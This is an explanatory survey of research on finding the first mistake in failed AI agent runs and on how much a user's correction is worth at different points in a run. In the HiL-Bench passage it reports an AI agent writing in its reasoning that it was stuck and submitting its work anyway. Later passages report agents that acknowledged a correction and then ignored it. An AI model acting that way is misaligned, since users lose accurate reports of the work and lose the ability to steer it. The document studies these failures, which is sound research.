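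Most of these tools count a step in a failed run as a decisive error if replacing it with a better one, while keeping every earlier step the same, would have made the run succeed. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps in one run can meet this definition, and follows the usual practice of looking for the earliest.

In the Q1 example, steps 2 and 5 both pass the test. Step 5 passes because the agent could still have queried April to June, whatever it had written earlier. Step 2 came first, so it is the earliest decisive error.

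Taken literally, the definition is too broad, because it can include steps that weren't mistakes. At step 1 the agent sensibly listed the tables in the database. If it had opened the company's accounting calendar instead, the report would probably have been right, so step 1 meets the definition. Annotators avoid this problem by considering only mistakes. The guideline in *TrajAudit*, for example, counts a step as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, not while it is still exploring several ideas.

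### A benchmark of failed coding runs

The same paper introduces RootSE, a benchmark of 102 failed runs by four coding agents on real software projects. The runs average 52 steps. The researchers started with 500 runs and discarded 88 because the task description was ambiguous and 48 because the tests checked requirements that the description didn't mention. They dropped another 262 because more than one test had failed, which could mean the agent made several separate mistakes.

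This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the runs in which a misreading was likely. The first cut would have removed the manager's request for Q1 revenue. RootSE can still include runs in which an agent misreads a clear request. The annotation guideline gives the example of an agent that, at step 1, reads a bug report as a request for a new function and then builds the wrong thing.

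Two annotators independently marked the earliest decisive error in each run, with good agreement (kappa 0.78), and a third person helped settle disputes. They then tested 30 randomly chosen labels. For each, they wrote a corrected version of the marked step without looking at the reference solution and let the agent continue from there. All 30 runs succeeded.

This is unusually direct evidence that the labels are useful, but it doesn't show that each marked step was the earliest one where a correction could have saved the run. The agent might also have succeeded on a second attempt without correction, and the researchers report no control for that.

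### Rerunning the agent with a control

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, added the missing control. They collected 62 failed runs from a simulated back office where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. A model reads a failed run, then names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the back office to its state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue, five times in all. It then does the same with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

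causal repair = success after the replacement − success after the original action

When the software restarted runs at a random step and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. If the control's success rate weren't subtracted, a model could get credit for choosing a step at random.

Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, at 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five runs that no model repaired.

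A model that agrees with others on the decisive step doesn't necessarily repair runs well. In 87% of the runs, GPT-6 Astra picked the step that other models most often chose, more than any other model did, but it ranked only eighth in repair. In one run, an agent failed to send a customer a complete and correct email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and at least four of five continuations from each rewrite succeeded. Three models went back to step 34 and had the agent look up an order, which worked in one to three continuations out of five. The later repair worked more often, so this benchmark shows where a run can still be saved, which may not be where it first went wrong.

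Most studies of agent failure never rerun the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a claim about what caused a failure needs to be tested with a rerun, and that researchers should first check that their saved states reproduce the original run. They checked 24 saved states from an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving that position fixed the problem. The final result was the same in every case, so checking outcomes alone would have missed the differences.

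Some failures may have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replay could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Across benchmarks, the share ranged from 0% to 87.4%. Where that share is low, the labelled step is usually the point where the agent gave up, so a tool that always names the last step scores well without reading the run. This shortcut doesn't work when the score depends on repairing the run. Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step of every run, and its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

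### How TrajAudit searches a run

TrajAudit first has a language model read the failed test and its error message and guess which stage of the work caused the failure. The tool then hides most of the command output, because this makes up about three quarters of a log. It keeps an output only if it contains a code change or a word such as "fail" or "exception", and replaces the rest with markers. Finally, a model reads the shortened log, which still has all the agent's thoughts and actions, and can open any hidden output before it answers. On average, the tool hid the output of 95% of the steps, and the model reopened about a fifth of these.

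Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, TrajAudit named the exact step in 52.0% of the RootSE runs, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods. It came within three steps in 65.7% of runs. Accuracy fell to 34.3% without the initial guess and to 38.2% without the hiding of output.

The model was slightly less accurate, at 49.0%, when given a correct solution to the task. The researchers suggest that the solution draws attention to the code changes and away from earlier planning errors, but the difference is only three runs and could be chance.

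Hiding output by keyword could make some misreadings harder to find. In the log of the Q1 run, the agent's statement that Q1 means January to March would stay visible. But if the agent had opened the accounting calendar, the tool would hide the calendar because it contains no error words. The model would have a reason to reopen it only after it had flagged the dates as possibly wrong.

### Why early errors are the hardest to find

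TrajAudit found more than half of the errors in the middle of a run but at most about a quarter of those in the first fifth. When it chose the wrong step, its choice came after the actual error in 81% of cases, with an average delay of 14.5 steps.

If a run goes wrong in the middle, the contrast between the sound steps before the error and the faulty ones after it shows where to look. An early misreading leaves too few sound steps for that comparison. In the Q1 run, only step 1 comes before the misreading, and steps 3 to 30 are consistent with one another.

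TrajAudit also picked a step that was too late in some runs where the agent had written faulty code early on. The damage from the code was hard to see at first, and the tool picked the step where it was most obvious.

A developer who returns the agent to a point 14 steps after the error will probably restore a context that still contains the misreading, along with files the agent built on it, which could undermine the repair.

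Reviewers can do better by comparing the agent's early statements with the original request, even if nothing in the log looks wrong. This should work when the request is clear, as with the bug report that the agent took for a feature request. For the Q1 report, the reviewer would also need the company's calendar, because the manager's message fits both readings.

### Six models look for the first mistake

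Rahman and colleagues tested six general-purpose models as judges, without a specialised tool. They gave the models the runs in TRAVERSE and asked them to identify the first mistake or say there was none. The table shows how often each model named the exact step in the failed runs and, for two kinds of task, how often it came within three steps.

| Judge model | Software repair, exact | Software repair, within 3 | Command line, exact | Command line, within 3 | Biology, exact |
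|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% | 52.6% |

No model found the first mistake in more than a third of the software or command-line runs. The biology runs were much shorter, which gave the models fewer steps to choose from, and there were only 38 failures.

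These scores are well below TrajAudit's 52.0%, but the judge models had a harder task. TrajAudit was told that each run had failed and could read the failing test, while the judge models had to decide whether anything was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 reported a mistake in only 32% of the failed software runs. In the rest it answered that there was no mistake, which counted as a wrong location, so its 7.2% partly reflects how rarely it reported a mistake.

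Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failed run is much easier than locating the mistake, but their figures support this less well than they seem to. They measure detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The best F1 scores were 69.9% for software and 88.2% for command-line tasks. A rule that reports a mistake in every run would score about 67.5% and 85.7% on the same runs. Five of the six models did worse than this rule on software, and all six clearly beat it only on the biology runs.

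### Training a small model to judge each step

Rahman and colleagues also trained a model, called Scout, to judge every step of a run. It is small by current standards, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The training data were 1,904 software and command-line runs whose steps already had labels. For each run, they gave Gemini 3 Flash the labels and had it explain why each step was right or wrong. They kept only the explanations whose verdicts matched the labels exactly, and trained Scout to reproduce them.

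They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding Scout when its own analyses were accurate. Designing the reward was difficult because most steps in a run are correct. If Scout had to label every step correctly to earn a reward, it would almost never earn one on a long run and would learn little. If the reward were its average accuracy on correct and wrong steps, Scout could score well by never reporting a mistake.

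The researchers therefore multiplied two recalls. *R*<sub>c</sub> is the share of correct steps that Scout marks as correct, and *R*<sub>i</sub> is the share of wrong steps that it marks as wrong. An invented run with 27 correct steps and 3 wrong ones shows the difference.

| Scout's answer | *R*<sub>c</sub> | *R*<sub>i</sub> | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks every step correct | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
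| Marks every step wrong | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Finds 2 wrong steps and wrongly flags 3 correct ones | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The product gives nothing for either lazy answer. But it also gives nothing until Scout finds at least one real mistake, which could leave it with no signal to learn from early in training. The full reward for a failed run therefore includes a smaller part for judging the run as a whole:

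reward = 0.7 × *R*<sub>c</sub> × *R*<sub>i</sub> + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)

For a successful run, Scout earns the larger part only by marking every step correct.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes better than much larger models, but they give no scores for that comparison. They do give scores for a different use, in which an agent attempts each task several times and Scout picks the attempt most likely to be right. On Terminal-Bench, the share of tasks solved rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. The gains were smaller for software repair (75.6% to 78.0%) and for biology (50.1% to 53.2%), which was not in Scout's training data. Most of the training runs came from Terminal-Bench, which may explain why the gain was largest there. On software repair, picking attempts with Gemini 3 Flash instead of Scout gave 77.4%, only three fewer tasks solved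 out of 500.

Picking the best attempt doesn't require finding the first mistake, so these gains are only indirect evidence that Scout can locate errors. Picking also helps with a misreading only if the agent read the request correctly in at least one attempt. If every attempt at the Q1 report covers January to March, Scout has no correct one to pick.

### Tracing which steps relied on others

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes DeFA, a tool that tries to trace an error back to its source. DeFA uses language models to map which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then picks out suspicious steps and traces where their errors came from and what they affected. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent used the table to count the films that appeared on two lists but missed *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the system reported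 five films instead of six. DeFA placed the error at step 16 because the table was correct.

DeFA found the exact step where the error occurred in 52.7% of the 184 failures in Who&When, a benchmark of multi-agent runs. Without the links showing how errors spread, but with the same candidate steps, its accuracy fell to 40.2%. Even with the links, DeFA found only 17.2% of the errors in the longest runs, which had 33 to 130 steps.

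*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint. In its example, an agent assumes at step 5 that a parameter is 40 without checking the configuration. It reuses the number at step 12 and presents a wrong result at step 20. The user objects that the configured value is 42. SIRCA labels step 5 as the origin of the error, step 12 as a step that passed it on and step 20 as the step where it became visible. A language model then proposes repairs, and the tool estimates, without rerunning the agent, whether they would resolve the complaint.

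This approach suits misreadings because a complaint supplies outside information that the log lacks. If the manager writes back that Q1 starts in April, a tool can search for the step where the agent decided otherwise. The results so far are modest. On 50 telecommunications runs with user complaints, SIRCA found at least one true origin in 47.3% of cases, but on average only about a fifth of the steps it named were correct, a slightly lower share than with simpler methods.

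### Repairing a conversation after finding the error

In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) tested whether an error takes less work to fix once it has been located. In their main experiment, an assistant plays twenty questions to identify an animal, food, object or place. Each answer rules out some candidates. If the assistant misinterprets an answer, it may rule out the right candidate and eventually guess wrong. The wrong guess shows that something went wrong earlier, but not where.

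Their method, Loci, works out which earlier interpretations would have to be wrong for each remaining candidate to be the right one. The score for interpretation *i* is

*c*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *b*(*x*) × [1 − *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)]

Here *b*(*x*) is the probability that the user wants candidate *x*, given the rejected guess and the earlier exchanges, and *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is 1 if the interpretation allows *x* and 0 if it rules *x* out. The score is therefore the total probability of the candidates that the interpretation rules out.

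Suppose an assistant is looking for a flight and has noted "before 6 p.m." and "under $300". The user rejects its suggestion, leaving three flights that are equally likely to be the one the user wants. Two cost less than $300 but leave after 6 p.m., and the third leaves before 6 p.m. but costs $400. Each limit's score is the share of these flights it excludes, which is 2/3 for the time limit and 1/3 for the price limit, so the assistant should suspect the time limit first.

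Loci drops an interpretation if its score is high, asks the user about it if the score is moderate, and keeps it if the score is low. The researchers compared this with other ways of recovering in free-form games, counting every extra question, check and wrong guess.

| What happens after the wrong guess | Average extra interactions |
|---|---|
| Start the game again | 41.8 |
| Check interpretations with the user, latest first | 20.2 |
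| Check interpretations with the user, highest Loci score first | 12.0 |
| Drop, check or keep each one according to its Loci score | 8.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, played both the assistant and the user. Using Loci's scores to find the assistant's faulty interpretations, instead of having the model find its own, shortened recovery by 41.1%. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the original misunderstanding may also distort the model's diagnosis. That is plausible, but Loci's advantage may instead come from calculating a score for every candidate, which the model did not do when it relied on its own judgment.

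Locating the error helped less when lost information was easy to recover. In conversations about bookings, where the assistant could ask for each detail again, Loci needed 2.6 extra interactions, compared with 3.2 for starting over.

Loci needs a complete list of what the user might want, and the simulated users always answered correctly when the assistant checked an interpretation. Repair is also simpler in a conversation, where dropping a false interpretation removes it from the assistant's record. In the Q1 run, the table, charts and summary would still cover the wrong months after the agent dropped its misreading. Similarly, Hu and colleagues' desktop agents rarely solved a task once an error had spread, even when they went back to its source.

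## What a correction is worth at different points in a run

If errors get harder to repair as they spread, a correction should be worth less the later it arrives. How much less depends on what the agent can still change and whether it acts on the correction.

### The value of information

The value of a piece of information is how much better a decision is likely to turn out with it than without it. Gulati and colleagues trace the idea to work by Ronald Howard in 1966. An answer that wouldn't change what the agent does has no value, and a question is worth asking only if the value of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three such drawbacks: the user has to break off other work, the agent has to wait, and too many questions wear down the user's trust.

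At step 2 of the Q1 example, the agent is 70% confident that Q1 means January to March, so if it goes ahead on that reading, it should expect a 70% chance of a correct report. Asking the manager would raise that chance to nearly 100%, so the question is worth about 30 percentage points. At step 3, when the agent's confidence has risen to 95%, the same question seems worth only 5 points, and by step 13 almost nothing. The answer would still save the report, but an agent that uses its own confidence to decide whether a question is worth asking has less and less reason to ask.

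The true value of an answer can also fall, because the agent has more to redo. If the agent has time and can undo its work, a correction at step 30 still leads to a correct report but takes more work. If it has no steps left, or has already sent the report to the board, the correction comes too late.

### The commitment model

Gulati and colleagues, who work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, propose a limit on what a correction can be worth at time *t*:

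*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × [1 − *C*(*t*)]

Here *V*(0) is the value of the correction at the start, and *C*(*t*) is the agent's commitment, meaning the share of its actions that already depend on the missing information. If a correction is worth 40 percentage points at the start, it is worth at most 30 once a quarter of the agent's actions are committed. This assumes that the agent can't undo committed actions. The real value may be lower, because fitting new information to old work takes effort.

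Gulati and colleagues expect commitment to grow at different speeds for different kinds of missing information. They use four kinds that Pu and colleagues defined.

| What is missing | Example request | What the agent doesn't know | Predicted effect of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary" | Which summary, and for whom | Value falls steeply |
| Context | "Send the report to the team" | Which team | Value falls steeply |
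| Input | "Use the latest dataset" | Which dataset, and where it is | Value falls gradually, since the agent may find the data itself |
| Constraint | "List top customers" | Top by revenue or by number of orders | Value falls, and a late correction may disrupt finished work |

Under these definitions, a missing time period is a constraint and an unfamiliar business term is context. The evidence on timing is strongest for missing goals, so it applies only loosely to the Q1 case.

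### Supplying the missing information at set points

To test the model, Gulati and colleagues used 84 tasks from a collection by Pu and colleagues, who had taken complete tasks from existing benchmarks, used a language model to find removable details, and deleted one or two from each. Pu and colleagues then ran agents on the shortened tasks to see whether the missing details mattered. The agents always failed on 37 of the 84 tasks and had mixed results on 28. On the other 19, they reliably worked out what was missing, so a correction had little to add.

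| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Using tools from outside services | 36 | 6 to 20 |
| TheAgentCompany | Office work in a simulated company | 30 | 6 to 49 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing real software | 18 | 1 to 121 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all the tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas. Each model worked under seven conditions. In one, it had the full instructions from the start, and in another, some information was missing throughout. In the other five, a message supplied the missing information 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. The message read like an afterthought from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask questions. With three attempts per condition, there were 6,048 runs in total.

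The success figures below are pass@3 scores. A model passes a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeds, so a score of 0.40 means that 40% of model-task pairs passed.

The percentages refer to the average length of a model's runs with full instructions. Since MCP-Atlas tasks take 6 to 20 actions, a message at 10% arrives after the first or second action. In a six-action task, the messages at 10% and 30% both arrive after the first action. An agent on a 300-step task would have taken 30 steps by the 10% mark, and these results don't show that a correction would still help as much by then.

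### Missing goals on two benchmarks

The decline was clearest for missing goals on MCP-Atlas. The table shows the success rate and how much of the gap between "never" and "from the start" each correction closed.

| When the agent learned the goal | MCP-Atlas | Gap closed | SWE-Bench Pro | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 100% | 0.83 | 100% |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 95% | 0.86 | 108% |
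| At 30% | 0.50 | 25% | 0.81 | 95% |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 10% | 0.67 | 57% |
| At 70% | 0.39 | None | 0.81 | 95% |
| At 90% | 0.39 | None | 0.71 | 68% |
| Never | 0.40 | 0% | 0.46 | 0% |

One MCP-Atlas task shows how a correction loses its value as a run goes on. The user wanted data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", and without clarification all three models produced JSON, a format meant mainly for programs. When the message asking for CSV came 10% of the way through the run, the agent wrote CSV from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions and start again. At 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format.

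On SWE-Bench Pro, a correction 90% of the way through a run still closed about two thirds of the gap. This is probably because the benchmark tests only the final state of the code, so an agent can rewrite a wrong repair and lose only time. The commitment model assumes that earlier actions can't be undone, which isn't true here. If nearly all of the work depends on the goal, as Gulati and colleagues argue, the model would predict that a correction at 90% keeps only a small part of its original value.

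The SWE-Bench Pro figures probably overstate the value of late corrections. In some of these tasks, a model with full instructions needed only one action on average, so all five messages arrived at the same moment. Gulati and colleagues kept these tasks to preserve the sample size and don't report how many pairs this affected.

The model's definition of commitment is also unclear. Gulati and colleagues define it as a share of the actions taken so far. Taken literally, this means that an agent whose first action depends on the goal is fully committed after that action, so a correction at that point would be worthless. On MCP-Atlas it was worth 38 points. If commitment is instead a share of the whole run, it can't exceed 30% when 30% of the run has passed, and the upper limit on the correction's value would be at least 28 points. The measured value was 10, so this version of the formula allows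 the steep fall but doesn't predict it.

### Whether a late correction is worse than none

Gulati and colleagues state in their abstract that asking for any kind of clarification after the middle of a run leads to worse performance than never asking. Their results do not support this. The table compares a correction at 90% of the run with no correction.

| What was missing | MCP-Atlas, at 90% | MCP-Atlas, never | SWE-Bench Pro, at 90% | SWE-Bench Pro, never | TheAgentCompany, at 90% | TheAgentCompany, never |
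|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Input | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Constraint | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Context | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.75 | No tasks | No tasks |

In most rows, a late correction either helped or made no difference. Only missing inputs on MCP-Atlas show a clear drop below "never", and that drop amounts to two or three of 28 pairs. A late correction can still do damage. In one office task, the user's rule that all figures must be in thousands arrived halfway through, and the agents introduced rounding and formatting errors as they rescaled a finished report.

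The contrast between goals and inputs is also weaker than the abstract suggests. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through a run. On MCP-Atlas, the agents' success rate on these pairs was 0.57 with full instructions, 0.46 when the missing input arrived 10% of the way through the run, 0.36 when it arrived at 30% or 50%, and 0.33 when it never arrived. A correction at 30% therefore closed only about an eighth of the gap, less than the quarter it closed for missing goals.

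### How much the samples can show

The MCP-Atlas goal figures come from 18 pairs of model and task. The agents succeeded on 14 pairs when the message came 10% of the way through the run, 9 at 30%, 8 at 50% and 7 after that. The large drop between 10% and 30% is a difference of only five pairs, and the later decline could easily be chance. Some pairs also share a task, so they aren't independent. The MCP-Atlas figures for missing context come from only five pairs.

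TheAgentCompany's 65 pairs for missing goals provide little evidence about timing because the tasks were so hard. Agents succeeded on only 20% of pairs with full instructions and 12% without, so timing could make little difference to the success rate. Where constraints were missing, no agent succeeded under any condition. MCP-Atlas had a similar problem with constraints, since agents succeeded 12% of the time with or without the information.

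Gulati and colleagues also looked for the latest point at which a correction brought a statistically significant gain. They found such a point, at 30% of the run, only for goals and constraints in tasks that agents always failed without the information. The samples were small, so later corrections may still be useful even though they showed no significant gain.

On TheAgentCompany, the models' scores on individual tasks were strongly correlated (0.78 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). Gulati and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect of timing depends on the task rather than the model. But the scores would also correlate if the models simply found the same tasks hard, which seems the better explanation on a benchmark where timing made almost no difference.

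The four models in the timing experiment are all from an earlier generation, and current models should run into fewer floor effects. On Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of a newer version of SWE-Bench Pro, and Muse Spark 1.1 scores 88.1% on MCP-Atlas.

### Wasted work

When a correction comes late, the agent has often wasted actions even if the task succeeds. Gulati and colleagues estimated this waste by looking at the actions an agent took before the correction and counting those that were absent from its run with full instructions.

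| Message arrives at | TheAgentCompany | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 0.7 actions |
| 30% | 9.6% | 39.7% | 4.3 actions |
| 50% | 13.7% | 49.2% | 5.0 actions |
| 70% | 17.6% | 52.6% | 8.3 actions |
| 90% | 21.7% | 52.9% | 10.4 actions |

Each percentage is a share of the actions taken before the message, so the number of wasted actions grows faster than the percentages. On TheAgentCompany, when the message came 90% of the way through a run, 21.7% of the actions before it had been wasted, which is about a fifth of a full run. Nothing was wasted when the message came at 10%, because office tasks tend to begin with steps that are useful however the task is read, such as opening a browser.

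These figures are upper limits. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records may list several before it finds the right one. Those actions count as waste, even though they told the agent something useful. Two runs with the same full instructions can also begin differently. This may explain part of the 38.4% on MCP-Atlas, where the count at 10% covers only the first action or two.

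### When agents ask

In a separate test on TheAgentCompany, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and ran 100 sessions with each.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | No questions | Not given |

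The prompt in these sessions warned the model that the task might be missing critical information and told it to use the tool to ask for it, although Gulati and colleagues describe the sessions as unscripted and the questions as natural. Gemini 3 Flash still asked nothing. GPT-5.2 asked, among other things, whether to use data for the first quarter of the fiscal or calendar year, which is the question the agent in the Q1 example needed to ask.

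The models asked their questions 43% to 50% of the way through a run, which is too late judging by the MCP-Atlas goal results. But these sessions took place on TheAgentCompany, where the timing of a correction had hardly any measurable effect, so they don't show that waiting hurt the models' results.

How often a model asks questions also depends heavily on the set-up. When Pu and colleagues tested the same three models on TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. On MCP-Atlas, they also gave Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user. In 300 runs, it asked 266 questions when told the user was in a live session waiting to answer, and 124 when told the user was a busy executive. The questions raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points in the live session and 16.7 points with the executive.

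Asking the user for missing details helped most models, though few recovered all of their lost performance. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every MCP-Atlas task in the set when it had full instructions. With details missing, it passed 47%, or 78% when it could ask a user. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and its score stayed at 79%.

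A judge model then looked for faults in the questions. It flagged timing in at most 4% of the runs that included a question, although Gulati and colleagues cite this analysis as independent evidence that agents ask at the wrong time. The judge flagged poorly worded questions in 45% to 97% of those runs, often because the agent had packed several questions into one. In 8% to 30%, the agent misinterpreted the user's answer.

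Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording could be harder for agents than a missing detail. An agent told to use "the file" tended to pick one confidently, whereas an agent whose instructions didn't mention a file was more likely to notice the gap. "Q1" is this kind of wording because it looks complete. Pu and colleagues deleted details from the tasks they published instead of making them vague, so Gulati and colleagues' experiment mostly covers the gaps that are easier to notice.

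### Gaps that appear only during the work

Even if early corrections are worth the most, asking the user every question before starting often fails, and Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) show why in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They gave each of 300 software and database tasks three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that the agent can't guess. One database request, for example, mentioned "quick pit stops" but did not say how short a stop had to be. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions aimed at a blocker.

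On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. Most of the blockers were invisible until the agent looked at the data. Likewise, nothing in the manager's message suggests that "Q1" has two meanings, but an agent that comes across a fiscal calendar in the database has a reason to ask.

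Trinh and colleagues score questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that address a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers it asked about. An agent that uncovers four of five blockers with 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives a score of 14.5%. The formula therefore gives low scores to agents that ask about everything as well as to those that ask about nothing.

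The models in the original study did badly. The table shows the share of tasks they solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
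| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

An agent had to resolve every blocker to pass, so one that asked good questions about three out of four still failed. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing a gap in what they knew. Claude often noticed the gap, but in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

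Newer models have closed much of this gap. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, Muse Wonder scores 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3%, compared with 38.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3% for GPT-5.3 Codex. These scores appear to be the percentage of all 300 tasks that each model solved. Opus 4.6's score is well above the 24% implied by the original study, so the set-up may have changed, and it is safest to compare models only within the leaderboard. The instructions also tell each agent that a knowledgeable person is available and to ask when it can't resolve something. The scores therefore show that current models can ask useful questions when invited to, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

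In ordinary work, agents have rarely asked their users questions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to the result after about 46% of their messages. Many requests need no clarification, so 3% isn't too low in itself, but the objections suggest the users did much of the correcting.

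### Whether agents act on a correction

Real sessions are also a better guide than benchmarks to how often agents misread requests. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for breakdowns that a developer had objected to, and found 16,118. In 27% of these breakdowns, the agent had acted on a wrong interpretation of the request. Nearly half of the misread requests had left out something important. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, and got a page that loaded more content as the user scrolled.

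Only 9% of the breakdowns were visibly resolved in the logs. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it did so without an objection. The gap is partly due to the method, because a mistake the agent caught before the developer complained would not have counted as a breakdown. For most of the other breakdowns, the logs don't show whether the objection worked.

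*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with agents that carry out tasks on websites. In 165 rewritten tasks, the opening request was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, and a later message corrected it, normally 60% of the way through the run. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models.

| What the later message did | Success with the message | Success without it |
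|---|---|---|
| Added a missing detail | 55% | 13% |
| Corrected a wrong detail | 54% | 2% |
| Removed an unnecessary condition | 52% | 30% |

The middle row is closest to a misreading, although the user made the mistake. Opus 4.5 went from almost certain failure to succeeding in about half of the tasks, and most of the gain came within ten actions of the message. Zou and colleagues did not report how often the models succeeded when the request was right from the start, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining failures came from handling the correction badly.

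They also varied the timing, and the results look nothing like those for goals on MCP-Atlas.

| Message arrives at | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 47% |
| 40% | 56% | 44% |
| 60% | 55% | 41% |
| 80% | 57% | 42% |
| Never | 14% | 13% |

A late correction helped Opus 4.5 at least as much as an early one did, and helped Sonnet 4.5 almost as much. An agent on a website can often search again with the right terms, so these agents may have had little to undo. Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models cope worse with late corrections, but the evidence is doubtful because the reported results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 are identical in every category from 40% onward, which suggests a copying error.

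Agents sometimes acknowledged a correction and then failed to use it. In one task, the user asked whether walking or driving to Carnegie Mellon University was quicker, then added that the trip should start from Randyland. One agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route. Another agent succeeded by changing the field and recalculating both routes. The agent in the Q1 example could make the same mistake by accepting the manager's correction and then drawing new charts from its old table.

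An agent can have a correction in its context and still not follow it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected corrections that programmers had given to coding agents, such as to clean up temporary files before finishing, and tested whether six models followed them in later tasks. The models met 31.6% of the requirements with no reminder, 55.0% with all the corrections written out in their context, and 70.1% when software also checked their work against the relevant corrections as they went along. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. The study tested standing preferences in new tasks rather than corrections to a task in progress, but the failure resembles the one on the map.

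One correction may also not be enough. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes an automatic monitor that sends corrections to coding agents while they work. Of the 244 runs that failed without the monitor and succeeded with it, 182 received more than one correction, and the average was 3.7. Some of those corrections may have been unnecessary, and many dealt with new problems that arose after an earlier correction.

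## Checks that can catch a misreading while the run is under way

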